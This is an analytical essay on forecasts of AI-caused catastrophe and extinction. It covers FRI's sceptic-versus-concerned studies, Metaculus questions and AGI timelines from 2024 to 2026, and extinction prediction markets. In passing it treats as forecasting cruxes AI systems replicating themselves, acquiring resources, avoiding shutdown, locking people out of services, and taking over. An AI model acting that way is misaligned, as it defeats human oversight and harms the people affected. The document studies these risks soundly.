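The ESPAI and the XPT left it largely unclear why estimates of AI risk differ so widely. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published two smaller studies of that question. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes a project in which people with opposing views looked for near-term events that would change their minds. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed specialists about warning signs and measured how informative each sign would be to a forecaster estimating the risk of extinction.

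The samples were small and mostly split between strong sceptics and very worried specialists, so their medians do not represent the views of experts or forecasters in general and are not comparable with the XPT or ESPAI medians. The studies matter here because participants said what would raise or lower their estimates, and faster AI progress was one of the factors they considered.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

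FRI ran the first project in April and May 2023. The eleven sceptics had all taken part in the XPT, had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and had impressed FRI or other participants with their reasoning. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the "concerned" group, FRI wanted people likely to put the risk above 10%. It began by asking staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, for names, then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field.

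Some readers of the XPT results, including the blogger Scott Alexander, had suspected that many participants had never properly engaged with the arguments for AI risk. This time FRI gave the sceptics background reading and arranged three question-and-answer sessions with specialists. Sceptics and concerned participants also met in pairs by video call every two weeks, and each had to summarise the other's view. Over the eight weeks, the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

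They were estimating the probability that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100.

| Group | Statistic | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | Median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| | Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | Median | 25% | 20% |
| | Mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median rose while their mean fell, but neither change means much in a group of eleven. The concerned group's drop is clearer, because six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs.

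Three of those six said one reason was how policymakers and the public were responding to AI risk. Governments were just starting to react to GPT-4. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more likely. Another went from 25% to 20% because important people were taking the risk more seriously than expected, and the third went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI "takeover", and one gave no reason.

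Estimates fell during two months in which AI visibly advanced. The people, the question and the statistics stayed the same, which is rare in this subject, but the group was tiny. Rosenberg and colleagues also point out an inconsistency. When asked how they would react if governments adopted particular policies, many concerned participants expected to change their estimates very little.

### Would a takeover count?

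In this study, an existential catastrophe meant human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse" beginning before 2100. A collapse meant that, for at least a million years, either world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, about a hundredth of its present level, or the population stayed below one million.

This definition leaves out most takeover scenarios. If an AI seized permanent control of the world but kept billions of people alive and ran a thriving economy, the question would still resolve as "no". Many people who worry about AI would call that an existential catastrophe, and it would count as disempowerment under the ESPAI's direct questions. The concerned group therefore probably thought a disastrous outcome was more likely than its 20% median suggests. The exclusion lowered at least one forecast, that of the participant who moved probability to takeover.

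The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) acknowledges in its summary of the project that its definition of "AI takeover" may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad, and that a better definition might produce more useful forecasts. FRI asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, and some participants did not think this would necessarily be bad.

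A broader definition would not have removed the disagreement. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, and three sceptics answered "never". FRI also asked about the probability of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. The sceptics' figure is much higher than their figure for existential catastrophe, so the ratio between the groups is smaller on this question, but the gap in percentage points is larger.

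### The search for cruxes

FRI uses "crux" to mean a question whose answer would change a person's forecast. It mainly wanted cruxes that would resolve by 2030. A good crux has an uncertain answer that could change the forecast a lot. Participants and staff produced about 250 ideas. FRI turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts and picked four for about an hour's work each.

The best crux for narrowing the disagreement concerned METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can find ways to replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. To measure its effect, FRI compared every sceptic with every concerned participant, which makes 121 pairs. In the median pair, the two people, whom FRI calls Blake and Yael, gave these figures:

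| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR reports these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if METR reports them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

An alarming report from METR would move Yael and Blake further apart, because Yael would become more worried and Blake would hardly react. If METR found nothing, Yael would become less worried and the two would move closer. FRI combined their two probabilities into a compromise of about 22% and used it to weight the two possible gaps. The expected gap was 21.48 points, a reduction of about 5%. A plain weighted average gives a slightly higher figure, 21.7 points, apparently because FRI measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale and converts the result back into points.

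The expected gap shrinks even this slightly only because the compromise assigns the reassuring answer a higher probability than Yael does. By Yael's own odds, the expected gap would stay at 22.7 points, because a consistent forecaster cannot expect to become less worried on average.

Other sceptics would react more strongly than Blake. The median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%, but that sceptic also gave METR only a 1% chance of reporting such abilities. To be consistent, someone at 0.1% has to expect large updates to be rare, with at most a 10% chance of ever rising above 1%.

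Each group's most informative question resolving by 2030 was about people like themselves. For the sceptics, it was whether the median XPT superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more in 2030. For the concerned participants, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who study how to make AI pursue the goals people intend, would say they had halved their estimates. If they did, the median concerned participant would lower their own estimate to 6%, while the median sceptic's would stay the same. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants took a change of mind among people they trust as a sign that important new evidence had appeared.

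Several popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median person in each group would learn nothing about the risk if US economic growth averaged 4% a year up to 2030, if the law required AI systems to be tested before release, or if AI wrote published review articles and best-selling apps on its own.

#### Arguments that both sides understood

The two sides could summarise each other's case well, so simple misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the gap. Sceptics thought extinction would require many things to go wrong, whereas many concerned participants thought survival would require many things to go right. Sceptics also gave little weight to theoretical arguments without real-world demonstrations, while concerned participants doubted that much can be learned from past cases about machines more capable than people.

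Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about how to interpret this. One suggested that people who predict a break with history must rely on theory, so their long arguments need not reflect a general preference for such arguments. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that the argument for AI risk is wrong too. That reader would have felt differently if the superforecasters had all moved up to 1 or 2%. The reply has some force, but those records come mostly from questions that resolve within two years, and nobody knows how well that skill carries over to forecasts about 2100.

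### Closer agreement over a thousand years

The groups' forecasts were much closer for a wider set of bad outcomes over a longer period. At a participant's suggestion, FRI asked about extinction caused by AI, a halving of the population, or a fall in average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10. These are the median probabilities that at least one of them would happen.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
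|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Each row is a separate median, so the columns do not have to add up to 100%. FRI uses the last row to derive a total risk of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Part of this agreement comes from combining very different outcomes. The two groups' median probabilities that AI intentionally causes extinction by 2100 were still 12% and 0.02%.

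Both groups also expected "powerful AI" by 2100, meaning AI that outperforms humans at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics gave it a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. The sceptics attributed their much later date for AI dominance to slow progress in robotics and a "long tail" of important tasks that would still need people. They also gave a 20% chance that society would develop powerful AI but not use it widely, for reasons such as cost or a collective decision.

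### Conditional Trees and the value of information

For the second study, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Interviewees estimated the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, as defined in the XPT. They then named an event that had at least a 10% chance of happening, usually by 2030, and would raise their estimate a lot. Next they named later events, assuming that the earlier ones had happened, to form a chain called a "conditional tree". FRI staff turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions.

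Eight superforecasters, whose risk estimates averaged 0.25%, and eleven concerned experts, whose estimates averaged 16.8%, then rated a selection of the questions. All eight superforecasters had been sceptics in the earlier project, so the two studies do not provide independent evidence about how sceptics think.

The ratings rest on a measure called value of information, which is the amount a person expects to learn about the final outcome from the answer to an earlier question. It weights the change in the person's estimate after each possible answer by the probability of that answer:

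Value of information = P(yes) × D(yes) + P(no) × D(no)

D measures how far the estimate moves. If the estimate goes from p to q, D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). FRI divides the result by the value of learning for certain whether AI causes extinction, and reports this as a percentage.

One superforecaster, for example, considered whether AI systems would, by 2030, shut large numbers of people out of things like their bank accounts, elections or the internet. This person put the risk of extinction at 0.1% and the chance of such an event at 0.5%, but would raise the extinction estimate to 10% if the event happened. Half of the original estimate therefore came from that one unlikely scenario (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%), and without the event the estimate would fall to about 0.05%. With these numbers, the formula gives the question a value of 0.0020. Knowing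 for certain whether extinction would occur would have a value of 0.0079, so the question provides 25% of the maximum.

None of the other seven superforecasters found the question nearly as informative. The average across all eight was 3.55%, which implies an average of about 0.5% for these seven. The 3.55% average still ranked the question first among those resolving by 2030. The top question in the full set was whether AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 without an effective response from the world, and it also ranked first because of one person. No difference between individual questions was statistically significant.

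The comparison with existing questions is somewhat firmer. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular AI questions from forecasting sites (p = 0.025). Among questions resolving later, the ratio was eleven, but the difference could have been due to chance. But the sites were not trying to maximise informativeness, and FRI had picked most of its own questions because they did well in a quick first round. FRI has since posted several of them on Metaculus and on the prediction market Manifold.

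### Should faster progress move the estimate?

The superforecasters would learn very little about the risk from most milestones in AI capability. On average they gave "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040 a 53% chance, but its arrival would barely change their risk estimates. By their answers, the question provided 0.14% of the maximum information. By the concerned experts' answers it provided 4.19%, and parity would lead them to multiply their estimates by 1.4 on average. Revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI, was a partial exception. If it doubled every two years until 2030, the superforecasters would multiply their estimates by 2.5 on average. However, in the quick first round, every superforecaster's answers implied that this question provided no information.

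One explanation for the weak response, from the first study, is that the sceptics already gave powerful AI a 90% chance by 2100. If AI can cause a catastrophe only once it is powerful, raising that chance to 100% would increase their risk estimate by just a ninth, from 0.12% to about 0.13%. By contrast, the XPT follow-up used a stricter definition of AGI, and the median superforecaster thought AGI unlikely by 2070, so shorter timelines could raise the risk estimate far more.

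The sceptics' estimates depend more on when AI could overpower humanity in the physical world. One of them said the risk would look substantially different in the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. If progress led them to move their date for AI dominance from 2450 to well before 2100, their estimates of the risk this century should rise a great deal. An earlier date for AI that does office work would not have the same effect.

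FRI asked participants how their risk estimates would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. The concerned participants split almost evenly, with six saying they would lower their estimates and five saying they would raise them. Across both groups, ten people would become more worried, eight would become less worried, and four would not change. Some thought such growth would show that people can control very powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign that dangerous AI was coming. Most participants seem to have treated events as evidence about the kind of world they would be living in, so their answers do not show whether they thought growth itself was dangerous.

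These predictions of future reactions are not very stable either. FRI asked concerned participants what risk they would assign if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. After about ten minutes' thought, their median answer was 37%. When FRI returned to the subject and gave them an hour, the median was 17%, below most of their initial estimates. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

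The second study also records how a few sceptics' estimates changed as AI advanced. Between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, the superforecasters' average probability of extinction rose from 0.25% to 0.94%. Seven of the original eight took part in the later survey, and five had not changed their estimates. One had gone from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%. Those two changes raise the average of the seven by only half a percentage point. The rest of the rise probably comes from a change of method, since FRI calculated the later figure from averaged forecasts for sixteen scenarios. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the two people may have been responding to events in the intervening months, or to thinking through the scenarios.

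## Metaculus forecasts from 2024 to 2026

Metaculus users have been forecasting AI catastrophe since 2018, on questions whose wording has stayed the same. Their forecasts cover the period since October 2023, for which the ESPAI has published nothing. In 2024 and 2025 they put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause at about a third. The probability that AI would be the cause, if one occurred, fell from just over a third in late 2024 to a quarter in June 2026. Forecasts of extinction stayed at 1 or 2%, apart from one jump to 7%, and the expected date of AGI moved back and forth between 2030 and 2033.

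### Six questions about catastrophe and extinction

Three of the questions build on one another. In *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, the user Tamay (2018) asked about a fall of that size within five years or less, from any cause. In *Ragnarök Question Series*, Tamay also asked whether AI will be the cause if such a catastrophe happens. To count as caused by AI, the catastrophe must result "principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)". The third question, in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), is whether an AI catastrophe, if one happens, will reduce the population by 95% or more.

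The other three concern extinction or something close to it. *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017) covers extinction from any cause. *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) is drawn from FRI's Conditional Trees study and counts only events that would have been extremely unlikely without substantial involvement of AI in the preceding year. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) has a deadline that depends on when AGI arrives.

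The table gives the community prediction on each date, the range containing the middle half of individual forecasts, and the number of forecasters. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Question | Date | Prediction | Middle half | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population falls by at least 10% by 2100 | 4 March 2024 | 36% | – | – |
| | October 2024 | 30% | – | 347 |
| | December 2024 | 35% | 15–50% | 368 |
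| | Early 2025 | 33% | 14–52% | – |
| | August 2025 | 35% | 10–60% | 398 |
| | October 2025 | 33% | – | 413 |
| AI is the cause, if that happens | October 2024 | 35% | – | 368 |
| | January 2025 | 36.9% | 15–75% | 380 |
| | Early 2025 | 40% | 15–75% | – |
| | Early 2025 | 30% | 10–66.6% | 384 |
| | October 2025 | 27% | – | 433 |
| | June 2026 | 25% | – | 468 |
| Population falls by at least 95%, if AI is the cause | Winter 2024–25 | 45% | 13–86% | 241 |
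| | Early 2025 | 50% | 15–87.5% | – |
| | August 2025 | 22% | – | – |
| | June 2026 | 30% | – | 329 |
| Extinction by 2100, any cause | 4 March 2024 | 2% | – | – |
| | January 2025 | 1% | 0.1–8% | 1,285 |
| | October 2025 | 1% | – | About 1,800 |
| AI reduces the population below 5,000 by 2100 | Winter 2024–25 | 1% | – | 44 |
| | Early 2025 | 2% | – | – |
| | October 2025 | 2% | – | 76 |
| Extinction five years after AGI | October 2024 | 1% | – | 70 |
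| | Early 2025 | 7% | – | – |
| | October 2025 | 2% | – | 142 |
| | Between late July and late October 2026 | 1% | – | 168 |

The forecast probability of a 10% fall in population hardly changed. Arepo, who collected several of these forecasts in a document in March 2024, recorded 36%. Metaculus showed 30% that October, and every later reading was 33% or 35%. But forecasters may have come to disagree more. The middle half of their answers ran from 15% to 50% in December 2024 and from 10% to 60% in August 2025.

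AI's share of the risk fell, but the size of the fall depends on the starting point. Metaculus displayed 36.9% with 380 forecasters in January 2025, and 30% with 384 soon afterwards. Four newcomers can't explain a seven-point drop, so some existing forecasters had probably revised their answers. The community prediction also gives recent forecasts more weight. By one rule of thumb, a question with *n* forecasters can shift substantially after about √*n* new forecasts, or about 20 here. The drop in those few weeks was larger than the drop over the following year or more, from 30% to 25% in June 2026.

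The question about a 95% fall is even less stable. Its prediction fell from 45 or 50% to 22%, then rose to 30%, while the number of forecasters grew from 241 to 329. Half of the answers are below 13% or above 86%, so there may be few near the median. A modest number of new sceptics could therefore move it a long way, even if no existing forecaster changed their answer.

#### The September 2023 figures

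A summary from 24 September 2023 put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 6.16%, up from 3.06% in June 2022. It put the chance that AI would reduce the population by at least 95% at 3.39%, up from 1.56%. AI was already the largest risk listed in 2023, ahead of nuclear war at 2.86% and engineered pathogens at 1.52%.

The 6.16% and the figures in the table were calculated differently, so comparing them does not show that the risk estimate has risen. The summary used the "Metaculus prediction", which gave more weight to forecasters with good track records, corrected for known biases, and was hidden from ordinary users on open questions. The table shows the community prediction, which tends to be much higher on these questions. After AI Impacts had published its 2023 survey, someone used one set of Metaculus questions to calculate the chance of a 95% fall caused by AI both ways. The community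 prediction implied 12.2%, and the version weighted by track record implied 3.7%, which is close to the 3.39% of September 2023.

This gap also makes it harder to say what Metaculus forecasters as a group believe. Those with better records on short-range questions gave lower risk estimates, much as the superforecasters did in the XPT.

### From a third to 1%

None of the six questions asks for the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100, but two of them imply one:

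P(AI catastrophe) = P(catastrophe) × P(AI is the cause, given a catastrophe)

Multiplying the two probabilities gave about 13% in early 2025 (33% × 40%). In autumn 2025 it gave about 9.5% (35% × 27%), with the first figure taken from August and the second from October. Using the October value for the first figure as well, 33%, gives 8.9%.

The apparent fall of about a third partly reflects which weeks one compares. The October 2024 readings implied a 10.5% risk of an AI catastrophe. In early 2025, AI's share was 30% at one point and 40% at another, so the implied risk for that period could be anywhere from 10 to 13%. If the overall chance of a catastrophe had not changed by June 2026, AI's share of 25% would imply a risk of 8 or 9%. The implied risk was therefore roughly flat or drifting down from late 2024 to mid-2026.

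The calculation itself also has weaknesses. Multiplying two medians doesn't give any real person's answer, and different people answered the two questions. More than one catastrophe could happen during the century, which makes it less clear what "the cause" refers to.

The result is several times higher than the 2.13% that superforecasters gave in the XPT for almost the same outcome. Most of the difference arises because Metaculus users think a catastrophe from any cause is much more likely this century. The XPT's superforecasters put that chance at 9.05%, so AI accounted for about 24% of their total, nearly the same share as on Metaculus in 2025 and 2026.

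#### Why the direct forecasts are so much lower

Metaculus users who forecast directly whether AI will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people put the probability at 1 or 2%. This is compatible with an implied risk of 9 to 13%, because a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity leaves over seven billion survivors. Other questions on the site cover outcomes between these two. In October 2025, the page for lbiii's question showed a 22% prediction, from 44 forecasters, that humans would die out within 20 years if the population fell below 400 million, about 5% of today's. The table below uses the 22% figure in both columns.

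| Step | Early 2025 | August to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Population falls by at least 10% | 33% | 35% |
| AI is the cause, if so | 40% | 27% |
| **Implied AI catastrophe** | **13.2%** | **9.5%** |
| Population falls by at least 95%, if so | 50% | 22% |
| **Implied near-extinction from AI** | **6.6%** | **2.1%** |
| Humans die out within 20 years, if so | 22% | 22% |
| **Implied extinction from AI** | **1.5%** | **0.5%** |
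| Direct forecast, population below 5,000 | 2% | 2% |

The difference between the outcomes could therefore explain the whole gap. The chain ends slightly below the direct forecast. One likely reason is that its last step, the 22%, covers collapses of every kind. An AI that had killed 95% of people might well go on to kill the rest, so this step should probably be higher when AI is the cause. If it were 60%, the chain would end at 4% in early 2025 and 1.2% in the autumn, on either side of the direct forecast.

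Who answers a question also matters, though less. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters put the probability of human extinction from any cause at 1%, and of AI alone reducing the population below 5,000 at 2%. These outcomes are nearly the same. A few thousand scattered survivors might recover, but estimates of the smallest population that can sustain a species in the wild have a median of about 4,200. As in the ESPAI, the narrower question got the higher probability. About 1,800 people answered the extinction question, while 76 answered the AI question, many of whom had presumably sought out a question on AI risk. Metaculus rounds small probabilities, so the second probability might be well under twice the first.

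Conditional questions are also easy to misread. Arepo's document gives "~48% (!)" as the probability that humanity develops AGI by 2100 and the AGI then kills more than 95% of people. The same document gives only a 36% probability that the population falls by 10% by 2100. The 48% probably came from the question that assumes an AI catastrophe has already happened, for which the forecast was 45% the following winter.

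#### When the catastrophe would come

Forecasters on Metaculus' *If there is an artificial intelligence catastrophe this century* (2019) predict when the catastrophe would happen. In early 2025, 161 forecasters gave a median of June 2036 and a 25% chance of it happening before the end of July 2029. Multiplying that 25% by the implied 13.2% risk of a catastrophe gives about a 3.3% chance of one by mid-2029. The XPT's AI experts had given 0.35% for 2030, and its superforecasters 0.01%. The respondents and the method differ, but a gap of this size in a near-term forecast suggests that the date question attracts people who expect both very early AGI and very bad outcomes.

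### Metaculus' expected date for AGI

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) defines AGI by four conditions that a single system must meet. One, whose wording appears in a copy of the question on another site, is passing a two-hour "adversarial" Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and audio with the system and try to expose it as a machine. According to The Decoder, the system must also have robotic skills, such as assembling a car from written instructions or a demonstration, along with expertise in many fields and high scores on difficult tests. It must also be able to explain its actions.

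| Date of forecast | Median date for AGI | Middle half | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | October 2031 | – | – |
| December 2024 | January 2032 | July 2027 to April 2043 | 1,437 |
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | – | – |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 | 1,499 |
| January 2026 | November 2033 | – | – |
| June 2026 | February 2033 | March 2029 to June 2041 | About 1,900 |
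| Between late July and late October 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 | About 1,900 |

The large change in the median date came before 2024. The Decoder reported in 2023 that the median had been in mid-2057 a year earlier. Since then the date has moved a few years in both directions and returned to about where it was, although the time remaining has halved from eight years to four.

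In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin (2026), who hosts the podcast of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, traced the forecast's shift from July 2031 to November 2033. Early in 2025, forecasters were excited about OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Forecasters later learned that training on mathematics and code did not carry over well to messier tasks such as booking a flight. More than two-thirds of the improvement seemed to come from running the models for longer on each problem, and there were not enough chips to keep increasing that time at the same rate.

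The mood changed again in December 2025, when programmers began using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for long projects. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin called the earlier episode possibly "the worst-timed thing" he had ever published. The Metaculus median was still February 2033 in June 2026 and did not drop to November 2030 until later that year.

These dates depend heavily on the definition, which 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* calls both too strict and too loose. The definition requires physical skills, and robotics is behind other areas of AI, so this requirement could delay the date well past the point at which AI can do most remote jobs. But a system could also meet all four conditions without being able to carry out long projects or produce new scientific ideas, the abilities that matter most to many people who worry about a takeover.

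Two other forecasts show the effect of the robotics requirement. By autumn 2026, users expected a "weakly general" AI, which involves an easier Turing test and no robotics, in September 2027. They expected the first superintelligent AI about 28 months later, around January 2030. Adding medians gives only a rough estimate, but that date is ten months before the one forecast for "general" AI.

### Do earlier dates go with higher risk?

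Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on* (2022) collects forecasts of the risk if AGI arrives in each of several periods. It grew out of a September 2022 discussion in *Forecasting thread* and became a Metaculus question the following month. In early 2025, the forecasts were 50% if AGI arrived in 2025 to 2029, 29% for the 2030s, 12% for 2040 to 2059, and 8% for the rest of the century. By that autumn, they were 50%, 28%, 16% and 15%.

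The table shows the overall risk under two illustrative sets of odds for when AGI arrives, both of which assume it arrives before 2100. Each total is calculated by multiplying the risk for each arrival period by the chance that AGI arrives in that period, then adding the results.

| AGI arrives | Risk if so | Later arrival: odds | Contribution | Earlier arrival: odds | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
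| 2025–2029 | 50% | 15% | 7.5 | 50% | 25.0 |
| 2030–2039 | 29% | 35% | 10.2 | 30% | 8.7 |
| 2040–2059 | 12% | 35% | 4.2 | 15% | 1.8 |
| 2060–2099 | 8% | 15% | 1.2 | 5% | 0.4 |
| **Total** | | **100%** | **23%** | **100%** | **36%** |

The first set of odds gives AGI a 50% chance before 2040, which matches Metaculus's median at the end of October 2022. The second is close to the February 2025 forecast, which had a median of April 2030 and gave a 75% chance by April 2038. If people kept their risk figures for each period the same, moving from the first set to the second should have raised their overall estimates by a little more than half.

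The best evidence of a link between the AGI and catastrophe forecasts comes from before 2024. Between June 2022 and September 2023, the forecast probability of an AI catastrophe, weighted by forecasters' track records, rose from 3.06% to 6.16%, while the forecast date for AGI moved from the middle of the century to the early 2030s. The questions and the statistic stayed the same, but the group of forecasters changed somewhat. ChatGPT and GPT-4 also came out during this period and could have shifted both forecasts independently.

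The AGI date has had no lasting trend since 2024, so there has been much less to explain. During 2025 it moved about two and a half years later. If that moved ten percentage points of probability from before 2030 into the 2030s, the overall risk should have fallen by about two points, from over 30%. The implied risk of catastrophe did fall that year, and by proportionally more, but it is too noisy to confirm such a small effect. The shift back to 2030 in late 2026 would be a better test, but the last reading of AI's share of the risk, 25%, is from June, before the shift. The only risk forecast dated after the June readings is the one for five years after AGI, which was 1%, down from 2% in October 2025.

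Like the ESPAI question that assumes HLMI, that forecast should change with timelines only if early AGI is more dangerous. Metaculus users rate early AGI as much more dangerous when they answer the question about arrival dates, so it is a little surprising that the five-year figure was no higher when they expected AGI in 2030 than when they expected it in 2033. The figure peaked at 7% in early 2025, around the time of the earliest median date in the table, but with perhaps a hundred forecasters, that could be a coincidence.

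#### A 50% risk and a 1% risk

Metaculus users put existential risk at 50% if AGI arrives before 2030, but they give a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI. Part of this gap again comes from measuring different outcomes, since existential risk usually includes disempowerment and also covers disasters long after the first five years. But other forecasts for five years after AGI also suggest that users don't expect a catastrophe by then. In the second half of 2026, 41 forecasters gave a median of 8.79 billion people alive at that point, with a 75% chance of at least 8.4 billion. Another 35 expected the world economy to be growing at about 7.4% a year.

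The two sets of answers probably came from people with different views. The question about arrival dates grew out of a thread of people interested in AI risk, and some of them may have gone on to answer it. One participant in *Forecasting thread* gave risks of 60%, 55%, 50% and 45% for the four periods from 2025, a much smaller decline than the community's. With those numbers, the two sets of odds in the table above would give 52.5% and 56%. Someone who thinks AGI is dangerous whenever it arrives has little reason to worry more if it arrives sooner.

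Conditional forecasts can also reflect correlation rather than causation. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of an election. If a bad economy makes a party more likely to win, a forecast of the economy given that party's victory will be pessimistic, even if the party does no harm. Similarly, AGI before 2030 might be associated with high risk because it would mean that powerful AI is easy to build and hard to contain. In that case, a government that delayed AGI by ten years would not reduce the risk from 50% to 29%.

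### Objections to long-range scoring

Metaculus rewards accuracy with points, but feedback is slow, as in all long-range forecasting, because the site can't score most of these forecasts until 2100. An analysis of the site's past questions also found that its forecasts are less accurate when the time to resolution is longer. Forecasters will get some limited feedback sooner. For example, if there is no AI catastrophe by the end of July 2029, people who put a quarter of the risk before that date will have reason to revise their forecasts.

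A better-known problem, which prediction markets share, is that nobody would be alive to be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction. One user commented on the extinction question that the best strategy is therefore to enter the lowest probability allowed, but called this "a pseudo humorous comment". Other forecasters may take the idea more seriously, which would lower the extinction forecasts but have little effect on forecasts of a 10% population fall, since most people would survive that.

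The incentive is very weak for questions about dates as distant as 2100. In a discussion of the comment, one person estimated a 6% chance that Metaculus will still exist then, a 1% chance that a given user will be alive, and a 15% chance that such a user would still care about the points. The combined chance is about one in 10,000, so even a slight wish to be accurate should outweigh the points. The incentive matters more for questions with closer deadlines, such as the one on extinction five years after AGI, which the user will_aldred scheduled to close in 2036.

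The small number of forecasters is a better reason for caution. Over a thousand people have answered the question about extinction by 2100, but the specific questions about AI have drawn between a few dozen and a few hundred. On these questions, one persuasive comment could visibly shift the community's forecast. An experienced user reported that one of their comments had arguably shifted the community's estimates of existential risk by about 10%.

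#### A median of 1% and a mean of 19%

As of the winter of 2024–25, 44 people had forecast on Metaculus whether AI will reduce the human population below 5,000. The median forecast was 1% and the mean was 19.1%. If each forecast counts equally, the higher half must have averaged at least 37%, because the lower half were all 1% or less. The community prediction of 1% therefore gives little indication of how high the forecasts in the upper half were.

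The mean was also far above the median on the question about extinction five years after AGI. In October 2024, Metaculus displayed a median of 1% and a mean of 13.2%. The two statistics were closer on that month's less extreme questions, with a median of 30% and a mean of 36.1% for a 10% population fall, and a median of 35% and a mean of 40.2% for AI as its cause. Using means instead of medians therefore changes the estimated chance of catastrophe little, but puts Metaculus users' estimate of AI-caused near-extinction at 19%.

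Neither statistic is clearly right, because the site cannot distinguish people who enter 90% or more to make a point from people who reached that number after careful thought. The split still shows that some forecasters are very worried, which would not be clear from the headline figure of 1% alone.

#### In the site's defence

80,000 Hours notes that Metaculus has a good record on near-term political and economic events. Few other sources of AI risk estimates have any public record. Anyone can look up Metaculus's old forecasts and compare them, which is partly why its contradictions are so well known. One forecaster who distrusts the site's long-range questions concedes that other sources may have larger errors that nobody can see, because they publish fewer numbers. When the research group Epoch combined judgement-based forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, it gave Metaculus a weight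 of 0.23, more than AI Impacts but less than Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with an excellent record.

Defenders also argue that a change in a forecast can be informative even when its level is unreliable. If the risk forecasts fell clearly after an international treaty on AI, that would be some evidence that forecasters thought the treaty would work. This is reasonable for questions with many forecasters, but it works less well for questions where the prediction has moved by seven points or more in a few weeks with no obvious cause.

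A good record in politics and economics also doesn't transfer easily to AI. 80,000 Hours notes that Metaculus forecasters seem unusually interested in AI, which could make them better informed or more excitable. Alexander reports that top forecasters, human and machine, have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI then solved one. Some of the experts Alexander spoke to deny that there is a general problem. But if forecasters still expect AGI too late, Metaculus users' own answers to the question about arrival dates imply that their overall estimates of the risk are too low.

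## Prediction markets on AI wiping out humanity

People who bet wrongly on a prediction market lose their stake, which should make them more careful than Metaculus forecasters, who risk only points. Manifold, where traders bet a play currency called mana, hosts many markets on AI extinction. Its market on AI wiping out humanity before 2100 stood at 14% on 12 June 2026, with 814 traders, according to Accrue's *Markets by James Dillard*. That is seven times the 2% that Metaculus users gave lbiii's question about nearly the same outcome. However, nobody could collect a winning bet on extinction, so the price may be far from what traders believe.

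### Why a 10% belief doesn't produce a 10-cent price

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a candidate wins an election, and a trader thinks the candidate has a 10% chance. The contract is worth 10 cents on average to that trader, who will buy it at 6 cents and sell it at 14. Trades like these push the price towards the traders' estimates, which is why people read the price as a probability.

Suppose a contract pays $1 if AI wipes out humanity before 2100, and a trader puts that risk at 10%. A hundred "yes" contracts at 10 cents each cost $10. The trader loses the $10 if humanity survives, and if it doesn't, no one is left to pay or collect the $100. "Yes" contracts are therefore worth nothing to someone who plans to hold them until the market resolves.

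Betting on "no" isn't attractive either. When "yes" trades at 10 cents, a "no" contract costs 90 cents and pays $1 in 2100 if humanity survives. Over the 73 years from the end of 2026, that is a return of about 0.14% a year. The same 90 cents invested at 3% a year would grow to almost $8. Even a trader who was certain that humanity would survive would have little reason to buy "no" and push the price of "yes" down.

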